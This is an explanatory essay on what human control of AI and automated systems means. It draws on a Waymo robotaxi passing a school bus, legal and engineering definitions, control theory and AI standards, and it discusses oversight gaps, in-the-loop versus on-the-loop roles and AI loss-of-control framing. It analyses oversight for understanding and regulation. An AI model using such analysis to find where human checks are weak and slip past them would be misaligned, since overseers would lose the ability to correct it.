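# What counts as human control of an AI system: legal and engineering definitions, system boundaries, and control in advance, at a distance or with delay

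## What it means to say that a person controls a machine

Road traffic treaties require drivers to be able to control their vehicles. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and much of the debate over autonomous weapons concerns a standard called "meaningful human control". These standards only work if an outsider can tell whether a person controls a machine. This is hard to judge because people use "control" for several different relations: steering a machine from moment to moment, holding authority over it, being able to stop it, or having built it to behave in a certain way. The driver of an ordinary car does most of this at once, so the differences rarely matter. They matter more in a driverless car, where software does the steering and different people may have built the car, hold authority over it and be able to stop it.

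### One car and five candidates

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, in breach of Texas law. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

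The agent in Michigan, Waymo, its programmers and the software all influenced what happened, and each is a candidate for who controlled the Jaguar. The agent gave the wrong answer but never touched the steering or the brakes. Waymo ran the service, was responsible for the agent's training and could change the software. Its programmers had decided long before that morning when the car would ask for help and what it would do with the reply. The software did the driving. A passenger, had there been one, would have been the weakest candidate. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of driving automation maintained by the engineering body SAE International, and *J3016* (2021) describes the occupant of a Level 4 car as a passenger who need not respond even when the system fails.

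Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the month after the incident, explains that the company's remote staff respond only to specific requests from the software, which can use their advice or reject it. About 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and none of them watches a car continuously. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, likewise told US senator Edward Markey that its software "remains in control of the vehicle" while remote specialists only advise. Markey had put the same questions to seven companies, and his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published later in 2026, concluded the opposite. It cited the Austin incident as evidence that remote operators "command significant power" over the vehicles.

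Waymo and Markey's staff disagree partly because they define control differently. Waymo means doing the driving, while Markey's staff mean the power to change what a car does, so both can be right about the same agent. The disagreement also depends on how often remote advice changes a car's plan, which all seven companies declined to disclose. The bus incident is evidence against the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but a single case cannot show how often the software fails to do so.

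### Smith's diagnosis

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina with an appointment in engineering, had described this kind of confusion a decade earlier in *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016). The article was written for the weapons debate but uses the automated car as its example. An engineer who hears that someone controls the car pictures a real-time loop of sensors and actuators, in which a controller keeps measuring a result and correcting it. A lawyer pictures a broad grant of authority from human to machine, much like the one a principal gives an agent. The public pictures runaway cars and killer robots. In the case of the Jaguar in Austin, the engineer would say the software was in control, and the lawyer would say Waymo was, because it let the software drive. A parent at the bus stop might well conclude that nobody was in control.

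Smith also distinguished two meanings of "control." To control something can mean to check it, by limiting or stopping it, or to commandeer it, by taking it over and directing it. Only commandeering implies total authority. A person with only a stop button, for example, can check a machine but cannot direct it.

Machines can check people too, which was the main point of his article. A speed limiter or an alcohol ignition lock restricts a driver without driving the car. Similarly, Waymo's software can reject a path that a human suggests during remote assistance. Tesla lets remote staff come closer to commandeering the car. It told Markey in a letter that, as a last resort, they may assume "direct vehicle control" of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. But the car's software must first grant them access, so the machine still checks the human who takes over.

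Having the power to direct or stop a machine is also different from using it, a distinction Smith draws between the ability to control and the exercise of control. For example, according to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company has built a tool with which a specially trained agent could prompt a stranded car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. A person who never acts can satisfy a rule that requires only the ability to control, and legal tests differ on whether they require ability or exercise.

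Smith argues that control is "more useful as a structure than as a standalone term". Anyone who wants to use the word should first describe the arrangement they have in mind. The description should state the arrangement's goals, inputs, processes and outputs as far as a human designer has fixed them, and which human or computer has authority over anything the designer has left open. Smith doesn't offer a better definition because he thinks that defining the word will not get rid of its other meanings. "Meaningful human control" had already acquired a second meaning. Its original proponents meant control over individual attacks, but others soon applied the phrase to whole weapon systems.

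SAE International took the advice and lists "control" among the terms discouraged in *J3016*. One reason is that saying a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that all human authority is gone. SAE prefers to specify who performs which part of the driving. It keeps "control" only for narrowly defined engineering functions, such as lateral motion control, and refers anyone who wants to use the word more broadly to Smith's formula.

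### The control claim

A judge applying a statute, or an official deciding whether a company has complied with it, cannot drop a troublesome word as a standards body can. They can, however, require a statement about control to specify six things: who is in control, what they control, toward which goal, with what information, by what means, and by when. A statement that specifies all six is a complete control claim. This form is a working tool devised for this reference and has no official standing. Most of it rearranges Smith's list, with a deadline added because a correct intervention that comes too late does not change the outcome.

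Filled in for two of the candidates in Austin, it looks like this.

| | The remote agent | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Who | One assistant in Novi, Michigan | The company, through its engineers and fleet managers |
| Over what | The answer to one question | The software, the remote staff and about 3,000 cars |
| Toward which goal | A correct reading of the scene in front of the car | Safe and lawful trips across the whole service |
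| With what information | The car's question and whatever images came with it | Logs of remote sessions, complaints from the school district, inquiries from regulators |
| By what means | A reply that the software can use or reject | Software updates, training, orders to the whole fleet |
| By when | Within seconds, before the car moves off | During the same event for an order to the fleet, weeks or more for new software |

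The company has used its powers. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo "directed our fleet to pull over and park", Smart Cities Dive reported. Its other means of control can be slow, as the school bus problem shows. According to the NTSB, the federal road safety regulator began looking into Waymo cars and school buses on 17 October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. A month later, the Jaguar passed the bus in Austin. The preliminary account leaves open whether the new software had not reached this car or had failed to fix the fault.

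So the agent had very little control at the moment when it mattered, while Waymo had a great deal of control but could not use most of it in the few seconds available. "Advice, not control" is a fair summary of the agent's column if "control" means driving, but the agent's answer still made a difference.

Smith wrote that asking who controls what inside a system does not necessarily reveal whether the system itself is under control. One could fill in the table accurately for every person and program involved in the Austin incident and still have a car that drives past children boarding a bus. He made a related point about the San Francisco power cut, writing on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for an operator whose remote assistance treats each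 car as independent.

### Gates and switches

Many writers on AI regulation avoid the word "control" and refer instead to a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Smith considered these phrases unhelpful. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) tries to make them useful by asking what a decision process would produce without the person, rather than where the person is in relation to the loop.

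Under one test, a human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, meaning when nobody outside it intervenes, but the human can step in to prevent, modify or override that decision.

Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with two neighbouring levels on a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale this is one more step in machine authority, but for Baum and Laux the human's role changes in kind, because an approval requirement is a gate and a veto window is a switch. If the human does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a full inbox, the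 machine acts under a veto window but not under an approval requirement.

A supervisor may watch a decision and deliberately leave it alone. If the decision needs the supervisor's sign-off before it takes effect, the sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. If it needs no sign-off, the watching makes no causal difference to that decision. Baum and Laux still think that much of good oversight consists of such watching, because the supervisor would have stopped a bad decision. The supervisor has the ability to intervene and has rightly not exercised it.

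A gate is often no stronger a form of control than a switch, because it guarantees only that a person does something, which may be just a click. Baum and Laux point out that a person who approves every decision without judging any of them is in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight, while a well-prepared supervisor with a switch may provide a good deal. The test identifies a person's causal position but doesn't show whether the person has the information, time and authority to use it.

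The kind of control a person has also depends on the decision, even within one car. Baum and Laux imagine a vehicle that needs human confirmation before it changes lanes but chooses its own route unless the human overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a human may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

The agent in Michigan is hard to place in this scheme. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, so the agent is not a gate for the driving as a whole. The agent does not hold an ordinary switch either, because agents cannot step in until the software sends a request. But the agent may still have been decisive for the single decision to pass the bus. Baum and Laux allow that a person can be necessary for one outcome without being necessary for the process that produced it. Whether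 the "No" was necessary depends on what the car would have done if the agent had answered "Yes" or had not replied, and the investigators have not yet published a finding on that.

The San Francisco power cut suggests that waiting for a human's reply can hold up a car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a human for a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. If a car stood at a junction because its answer had not come, then for those minutes the human's advice was in effect permission that the car needed to proceed, whatever Waymo intended.

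The loop phrases also lump together kinds of control that differ in timing. A person can exercise control before a system acts, by setting its goals and limits; during the action, by approving or intervening; or afterwards, by reviewing what happened and correcting what comes next. Baum and Laux draw the line between "during" and "afterwards" at the moment the decision takes effect, however long that takes. If a company holds back a week's decisions until they have been reviewed, the review still counts as control during the decision. In Austin, Waymo's engineers had decided beforehand when the car would ask for help, the agent replied while the car waited, and the investigators arrived long after the bus had left.

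## How engineers define control

The loop of sensors and actuators that Smith's engineer pictures is a concept in control theory, the mathematical study of how to make machines and processes behave as somebody wants. Control theory has exact definitions of control and of several related properties, and standards bodies have written their own for electrical equipment, AI systems and cars. These definitions differ, and some use the same word for quite different things. A room heater is enough to illustrate the differences.

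### The feedback loop

A tenant sets a thermostat to 20 °C. Engineers call this goal the reference or set point. The sensor, a thermometer, reads 18 °C. The thermostat compares the reading with the goal and, because the room is two degrees too cold, sends the heater a command to switch on. The heater is the actuator, the part that acts on the room. As the room warms, the readings rise, and at 20 °C the thermostat sends the command to switch off.

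If someone opens a window, cold air lowers the room's temperature. Engineers call this a disturbance, an influence on the temperature that does not come from the heater. The thermostat has no information about the window and needs none, because it turns the heater back on whenever the temperature reading no longer matches the goal. The room's temperature thus influences itself through the thermostat. Electropedia's *closed-loop control* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), identifies this loop as the distinguishing feature of feedback control.

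The loop responds to readings, though, which can be wrong. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which explains robotics to military lawyers, Letendre (2020) stresses that a robot's controller works from its sensors' representation of the world, which may differ from the world itself. Her example is a robot whose only sensor is a thermal camera. It can map temperatures but has no data on distance or speed. A thermostat in direct sunlight has a similar problem. It may read 20 °C while the rest of the room is at 16 °C, so the heater stays off even though the thermostat is comparing and commanding correctly. In Austin, too, the car received the wrong answer about the school bus as information, so the steering and brakes may well have done exactly what the software commanded.

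### Control without measurement

Suppose the room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. On a 10 °C day, a heater running steadily at 1,000 watts will hold it at 20 °C. A landlord who has worked this out can leave out the thermostat and fix the heater at 1,000 watts, and the room will stay at 20 °C until the weather changes. If the outdoor temperature drops to 0 °C, the heater's output stays the same and the room cools to 10 °C. A thermostat with a 2,000-watt heater would have kept the room at 20 °C by running the heater at full power.

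The landlord's arrangement is open-loop control. IEEE's *Open Loop Systems* explains that the controller computes its commands from the reference alone, so the system cannot detect or correct disturbances. Some open-loop systems do respond to disturbances they can measure directly. The landlord could fit an outdoor thermometer and supply 100 watts for each degree of difference, which would counter a cold front before the room cooled. Engineers call this feedforward. It is quicker than feedback, but it handles only the disturbances the designer thought of, so it would not compensate for an open window.

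Engineers call all of these arrangements control. Electropedia's *control* (2013) defines it generally as "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives", which does not require measuring the result. Electropedia's *sequential control* (2013) even counts a program that moves step by step through fixed conditions, like a washing machine's, as a form of open-loop control.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification also known as TS 8200, defines control more narrowly, as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when the two do not match. The landlord's fixed heater therefore counts as control in the IEC vocabulary but not under the ISO/IEC definition. The same is true of a company that sets limits for an AI system and never looks at the results. The committee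 probably did not mean to exclude open-loop systems, since a later clause covers them, but a lawyer who copied the definition into a contract would get the narrow meaning.

### What inputs can reach and what outputs can reveal

Both arrangements assume that the heater can warm the room. Control theory has a test for such assumptions, called controllability, which goes back to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1960. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do next. The system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any initial state to any final state in a finite time. One textbook chapter, *Controllability and Observability*, describes this roughly as "an ability to do whatever we want with our system".

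For a large class of systems, engineers write the behaviour as

$$x' = Ax + Bu$$

Here *x* is the list of state variables and *x′* is the rate at which each changes. The input *u* is whatever the controller can set. The matrix *A* describes how the state variables affect one another, and *B* describes how the input acts on them.

The heated room needs two state variables, because the heater has to warm up before the room does. Let *h* be the heater's temperature and *r* the room's, both in degrees above the outdoor temperature, let *u* be the heater's power in kilowatts, and count time in hours. Plausible figures for a small room with a heavy radiator are

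$$h' = -2h + 2r + 20u$$

$$r' = h - 2r$$

According to the first equation, each kilowatt warms the heater by 20 degrees an hour, while the heater loses 2 degrees an hour for every degree by which it is hotter than the room. The second equation combines two flows. The room gains one degree an hour for every degree by which the heater is hotter, and loses one for every degree by which the room itself is warmer than outdoors. This is the landlord's room again. A steady kilowatt holds it 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature, with the heater at 20 degrees above. In matrix form,

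$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}20\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Kalman's rank test places the columns *B*, *AB*, *A²B* and so on side by side, up to the power *n* − 1 for a system with *n* state variables. The system is controllable if the resulting matrix has rank *n*, which means that *n* of its columns are independent of one another. Higher powers add nothing, because a theorem named after Cayley and Hamilton guarantees that they are combinations of the earlier ones. With two state variables the test needs only *B* and *AB*:

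$$\begin{pmatrix}B&AB\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}20&-40\\0&20\end{pmatrix}$$

Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system passes. The zero in the first column means that the input does not act on the room directly. The 20 below the −40 means that the input affects the room through the heater.

If the heater is moved into a perfectly insulated cupboard, no heat passes between it and the room, so the equations reduce to *h′* = 20*u* and *r′* = −*r*. *AB* is then a column of zeros, the rank falls to 1, and no setting of the dial has any effect on the room.

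Observability is the companion property. Electropedia's *observability* (2013) defines it as the ability to determine the initial state by observing the inputs and outputs for a finite time. The outputs are whatever the sensors measure, here only the room's temperature. The heater has no thermometer of its own, but rearranging the second equation gives *h* = *r′* + 2*r*. If the room is 6 degrees above the outdoor temperature and warming by 2 degrees an hour, the heater must be 14 degrees above the outdoor temperature. So the system is observable, provided the thermometer is good enough to show how fast the room is warming. The matching rank test stacks *C* (the matrix that picks out the measured variables) on top of *CA*.

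This inference also fails when the heater is in the cupboard. Friedland's *Controllability and Observability*, a textbook chapter with the same title as the one above, sorts state variables by whether the input affects them and whether they show up in the output. The dial changes the heater's temperature, which the tenant can't see from the room, but not the room's temperature, which the thermometer shows. The tenant therefore has a working dial and a working thermometer but no control over the room, and the heater could overheat without the thermometer showing it. The supervisor of an AI system can be in a similar position if the buttons they have do not affect what their dashboard shows.

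Passing the rank test means less than the word "controllable" suggests. The test allows inputs of any size and either sign, as if the heater could also cool, so a real heater may be unable to reach states that the mathematics allows. A system may also be unable to stay in a state it can reach. Some input will bring the heater to 15 degrees and the room to 10, but at that point the room is cooling by 5 degrees an hour at any dial setting. For equations with more complicated terms, the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Motion* uses four versions of controllability. None of this mathematics depends on anyone using the heater, so the heater and room pass the test even if the dial is in a locked office and nobody has touched it for years.

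### Enough responses for the disturbances

In the 1950s, the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, which relates the number of different disturbances that can affect a system to the number of different responses available to its controller. If, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes, then a controller with *R* responses facing *D* disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below *D* divided by *R*.

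Suppose the landlord's room has a heater with three settings: off, 1,000 watts and 2,000 watts. The outdoor temperature takes six values, each lasting long enough for the room's temperature to settle.

| Outdoor temperature | Heater setting | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | Off | 20 °C |
| 15 °C | Off | 15 °C |
| 10 °C | 1,000 W | 20 °C |
| 5 °C | 1,000 W | 15 °C |
| 0 °C | 2,000 W | 20 °C |
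| −5 °C | 2,000 W | 15 °C |

Six disturbances divided by three responses gives two outcomes, as the table shows. Each setting brings the room to 20 °C at only one outdoor temperature, so any three settings can do so at no more than three of the six. Covering all six takes six settings, from off to 2,500 watts in steps of 500. A thermostat partly overcomes this limit by switching the heater on and off quickly, because a 2,000-watt heater that is on for a quarter of the time supplies 500 watts on average. But switching cannot raise the average above 2,000 watts, so at −5 °C the room still gets no warmer than 15 °C.

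Having enough responses doesn't guarantee control, since the controller must also pick the right one. The number needed depends on the goal. If the tenant only wants the room to stay at 14 °C or above, three settings are enough. A stop button may be enough to keep a machine from hitting anyone, if stopping is safe, but not to make it finish its job. A single order to a whole fleet, like Waymo's in San Francisco, has the same limitation when cars are blocking one another.

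*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions for being in control: requisite variety, the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, and sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. Its notion of variety also includes how often a system can intervene and whether its decision-making will use all the power it has. In this sense, a landlord who owns a 2,500-watt heater but refuses on principle to run it above 1,000 watts has only the variety that 1,000 watts allows.

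### The wording of the standards

The word "controller" means different things in different standards. The IEC's Electropedia entry *controller for closed-loop control* (2013) defines it as a functional unit made up of a part that compares and a part that generates the command. ISO/IEC defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent that performs a control". In the heated room, the thermostat is the controller under the IEC definition, but the tenant could be the controller under the ISO/IEC one.

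Definitions of "controllability" vary more. Electropedia (2013) follows control theory, in which a system is controllable if it can be brought to any desired final state in a finite time. TS 8200 takes its definition from ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a general AI vocabulary, which defines controllability as a property of an AI system that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". TS 8200 adds that the system must be able to represent its state to the controller well enough to be controlled, and to change its state by accepting and executing the controller's instructions.

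These conditions resemble observability and controllability in the mathematical sense, but the second condition is much weaker than mathematical controllability. Kalman's test requires that inputs can move the system into any state, while TS 8200 requires only that instructions have an effect, which a single off switch could provide. The specification's "out of control state" is correspondingly narrow. It covers only unsafe states in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has failed. A driverless car that speeds past a school bus while still able to receive and obey a stop command would not be out of control in this sense, although people would call it that in everyday speech.

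The AI vocabulary also reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". Under these definitions, a robotaxi is automated, not autonomous, as long as its company decides where it may drive and what it is for.

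ISO/IEC TS 8200 acknowledges the confusion by listing related standards that use "control" in other ways. In one of them, on AI risk management, the word means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk, which is closer to how a manager uses it than how a control engineer does.

Car makers use another definition, from ISO 26262, the main standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), part of a European taxonomy of automated driving, summarises the standard's term "controllability" as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with support from external measures. Those people may be the driver, the passengers or somebody near the car. For each hazard, safety engineers estimate this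 ability, how severe an injury could be and how often people are exposed to the situation. Together, these estimates determine which of four levels of safety requirements applies, and the requirements are stricter when people are less able to avoid the harm.

Controllability is a property of an event and the people involved in it. The same power-steering failure in the same car may be easy to handle in a car park and nearly impossible to handle on a mountain road. ISO has marked *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers the concept phase of development, for revision, so the wording may change.

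### One thermostat under five definitions

Suppose the landlord installs a proper thermostat, sets it to 20 °C and seals it in a locked box. The landlord keeps the key.

| Definition | What it requires | The sealed thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Control, IEC 60050-351 | Purposeful action on a process to meet specified objectives | Meets it |
| Control, ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Monitoring the output, comparing it with the expected output, correcting it | Meets it |
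| Controllability, IEC 60050-351 | Inputs that can bring the system to any desired state in finite time | Heater and room meet it in the model above |
| Controllability, ISO/IEC 22989 and TS 8200 | A controller who can learn the system's state and intervene | Fails for the tenant, holds for the landlord |
| Controllability, ISO 26262 | People involved who can avoid harm by reacting in time | Meets it if the tenant can open a window or leave |

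ISO and IEC wrote the last two definitions in the table for AI systems and road vehicles, so they apply to a thermostat only by analogy. Even so, they give different results. If the thermostat jams and the heater keeps running, the tenant can do nothing to the heater but can easily avoid being harmed by it, so the hazard is controllable even though the tenant has no control over the machine.

An empty driverless taxi can reverse this result. Its software runs many feedback loops and the company can order it to pull over, so it does well on the first four definitions, at least while the radio link works. But if its brakes fail, there is no driver to react. Only people outside the car can still avoid harm, and they may not know anything is wrong. The company could truthfully call the car controllable in a filing about AI while its safety engineers rate a brake failure in the same car as practically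 uncontrollable. Smith's advice to describe the arrangement before using the word "control" applies to engineers too.

### Whose goal

Chin and colleagues quote two textbooks on control engineering. One gives the purpose of a control system as obtaining "a desired output with desired performance", and the other as making some output "behave in a desired way". Neither definition specifies who desires this. A training text, *Principles of Control Systems*, is unusually explicit in leaving that person out, describing a system that keeps the water in a tank at a level preset by an operator "who is not part of the system".

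Engineers can reasonably leave out who set the target, because the loop works the same way whoever chose it. This is why one set of equations can describe a tank, a room and an aircraft. But suppose the landlord sets the sealed thermostat to 16 °C to save money, and the tenant is cold. The landlord would say the heating is better controlled than ever, but the tenant would deny that anyone has it under control, even though the loop measures, compares and corrects without fault.

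Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, a tenant who likes 16 °C isn't in control of the temperature if someone else set the thermostat to 16 °C. The definition also covers companies and governments, whose means of control are often not physical. The paper leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two people can apply the definition honestly to the same case and disagree. The definition also doesn't require a right to control, so a burglar who picks the lock and turns the thermostat up to 25 °C can meet it.

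The word "authorized" in the ISO/IEC definition of a controller would exclude the burglar, but TS 8200 does not specify who gives the authorisation. Its introduction states that it "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". Other fields include authority in their definitions of control. One military definition that Chin and colleagues quote describes control as a form of authority that a commander exercises over subordinate organisations, and it includes responsibility for carrying out orders.

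The gap widens when a machine has several goals at once. Letendre imagines a weapon with one rule against firing at a child and another that lets it fire at a person who is shooting at friendly soldiers. Someone who shoots at the soldiers while holding a child hostage triggers both rules. She explains that engineers have methods for such conflicts, such as ranking the rules or giving each a vote. Control theory does not supply the ranking or the votes. Somebody has to decide how much the child's life counts, usually long before the weapon encounters the situation, and none of the definitions in the table identifies who should decide or who is accountable for the result.

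## How different branches of law define control

Legal tests of control usually start from who has to answer for the result, a question control theory leaves out. A court or regulator needs somebody to hold liable, punish or supervise, and often uses "control" to connect that person to what another person, a company or a machine has done. Some tests require only that somebody had power, whether or not they used it, while others require proof that they used it. In European data protection law, control depends on who decided what the data are for, while in a US drink-driving case it can depend on which seat a person was sitting in.

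### Power held in reserve

Congress used the word "control" throughout the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and deliberately left it undefined. It wanted investors to know who really ran a company, and it made anyone who controls a lawbreaker liable along with the lawbreaker. It was partly worried about "dummies", people or companies that break the law on somebody else's behalf. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) quotes the 1934 House committee, which thought it "difficult if not impossible" to list the ways of exerting actual control. The committee knew that people often ran companies while owning much less than half the stock.

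Companies still had to fill in forms that asked who controlled them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) at first gave them several inconsistent definitions, then in 1948 adopted a single one for both Acts, which has barely changed since. It defines control as having, directly or indirectly, the power to direct a company's management and policies or to have someone else direct them, whether through voting shares, a contract or any other means. The definition sets no threshold, and Laster, a Delaware judge, quotes a practitioner's remark that there is "no slide rule computation" for it. Failing to name a controlling person can still have serious consequences. In 1939, before the uniform definition, the SEC issued a stop order against the Doris Ruby Mining Company for leaving one out of its registration statement.

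Smith reads the SEC's definition as requiring only that a person possess power, not exercise it. The word "possession" supports his reading, although the rule doesn't say this explicitly. In the US rules for screening foreign investment, *Sec. 800.204 Control* of the Code of Federal Regulations does say it explicitly, defining control as a power to decide important matters "whether or not exercised". Courts have applied a more mixed test when investors sue. In *Metge v. Baehler* (1985), a federal appeals court required proof that the defendant had actually exercised control over the company's operations in general, but only that the defendant had the power to control the particular transaction in dispute.

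In agency law, control also depends on the power a party holds. An agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and subject to that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats an agent as an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. The classification matters because the employer, who can direct the work and profits from it, normally pays for harm that an employee negligently causes on the job.

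California's Supreme Court applied the employment test in *Ayala v. Antelope Valley Newspapers* (2014). Newspaper carriers wanted to sue as a group, claiming that the publisher had wrongly treated them as independent contractors. The trial judge refused because the publisher supervised some carriers more closely than others. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have considered how much control the publisher had the right to exercise over each carrier, rather than how much it exercised. If the publisher held that right under much the same contract with every carrier, the question could be decided for the whole group, even if the publisher seldom used the right. The *Restatement* takes the same view of agency generally, and adds that physical distance between principal and agent does not end the right to control.

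A lender can acquire this kind of control without meaning to. In the 1981 case *Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill*, the grain company Cargill had financed a local grain elevator that failed owing farmers about $2 million. Cargill could inspect the elevator's books, the elevator needed Cargill's consent to take out a mortgage or pay a dividend, and Cargill's staff repeatedly sent it recommendations. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that Cargill had become the elevator's principal and was liable for its debts to the farmers. Many of these powers would be ordinary in a loan agreement, but the court relied on their combined effect.

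### The commander who does nothing

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that he neither ordered nor committed. The forces that committed them must have been under his "effective command and control" or "effective authority and control", and the crimes must have resulted from his failure to control those forces properly. He must also have known or had reason to know of the crimes, in the sense that he "should have known", and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, repress them or report them for investigation. The standard is narrower for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

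In cases of command responsibility, international courts define effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. A title is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a general whose troops ignore him lacks that ability and a warlord with no rank may have it. The offence is failing to use the ability. This rule is meant to stop people who could have prevented atrocities from defending themselves by pointing out that they gave no order.

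The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, shows how much depends on the word "reasonable". His troops killed, raped and looted in the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him in 2016, but its Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had not properly assessed the measures Bemba took, and had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops remotely in a foreign country. His distance from the troops reduced what the majority thought the law could require him to do with his power over them, but it did not defeat the claim that he had that power.

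### States and the armed groups they support

The phrase "effective control" has a stricter meaning in the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state is responsible for what a private group has done. A state is responsible only for its own conduct. To prevent states from avoiding responsibility by hiring others, international law also treats people's conduct as the state's own if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The amount of control required is disputed.

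In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped, and whose operations it had helped to plan. The court held that this support did not make the contras' violations of humanitarian law acts of the United States, because that would have required effective control of the particular operations in which the violations occurred. American control of another group, the "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", did meet this standard. American agents paid and supervised these men and gave them specific jobs, such as mining Nicaraguan ports.

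ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, rejected the Nicaragua test for organised armed groups in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It reasoned that members of such a group act within a chain of command, so a state that controls the whole group need not order each act. The tribunal therefore required only "overall control". Money, weapons and training are still not enough on their own, but a state has overall control if it also helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's general military activity. For lone individuals and loose crowds, the tribunal still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval after the fact.

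In the Tadić case, the same facts failed one test and passed the other. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Yugoslavia's relation to the Bosnian Serb army in 1992. The trial judges used the effective control test and acquitted Tadić on those charges. The appeal judges applied the overall control test to the trial judges' findings of fact and concluded that the Bosnian Serb army had been acting on Yugoslavia's behalf. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* records that the appeal judges then convicted him of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions.

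The International Court of Justice (2007) returned to the question in a case that Bosnia had brought against Serbia, when it considered whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. It first asked whether the Bosnian Serb forces were completely dependent on Serbia, which would have made all their acts attributable to Serbia. They weren't, because they had a "qualified, but real" margin of independence. The court then asked whether Serbia had given instructions or exercised effective control in the operations where the killing took place, and did not find that it had. It rejected overall control as a test of responsibility because that test stretches the connection between a state and the wrongful act "almost to breaking point".

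In a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (2007), Vice-President Al-Khasawneh argued that this was too strict and that overall control suits cases where the state and the armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. He has a point about proof, since a government that shares an aim with its proxy has little need to issue orders that a court could later find. The majority answered that the rules of attribution do not change with the gravity of the crime.

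### Deciding the purpose, and sitting in the driver's seat

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the "controller", which Article 4(7) defines as the person or body that "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. A company that processes data for the controller is a "processor" and has fewer duties. The distinction prevents an organisation from avoiding its responsibilities by hiring another company to process the data.

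An organisation can be a controller without processing any data itself, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 in a case about a Covid-19 app. Lithuania's public health centre had asked a company to develop an app for following people exposed to the virus. The company put the app online, where it collected users' details, but the centre never bought it. The court held that the centre could still be a controller if it had helped decide what the app was for and how it would work, even if it had not expressly agreed to the release. The centre would not have been a controller if it had expressly objected before the release, so the court did give weight to the chance to stop it.

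Most US states punish people who drive drunk, and many also punish drunk people who are in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, even if they have not decided to drive it. The second offence is preventive, since it allows the police to act before the car moves. But it also catches people who got into a car because they had decided not to drive.

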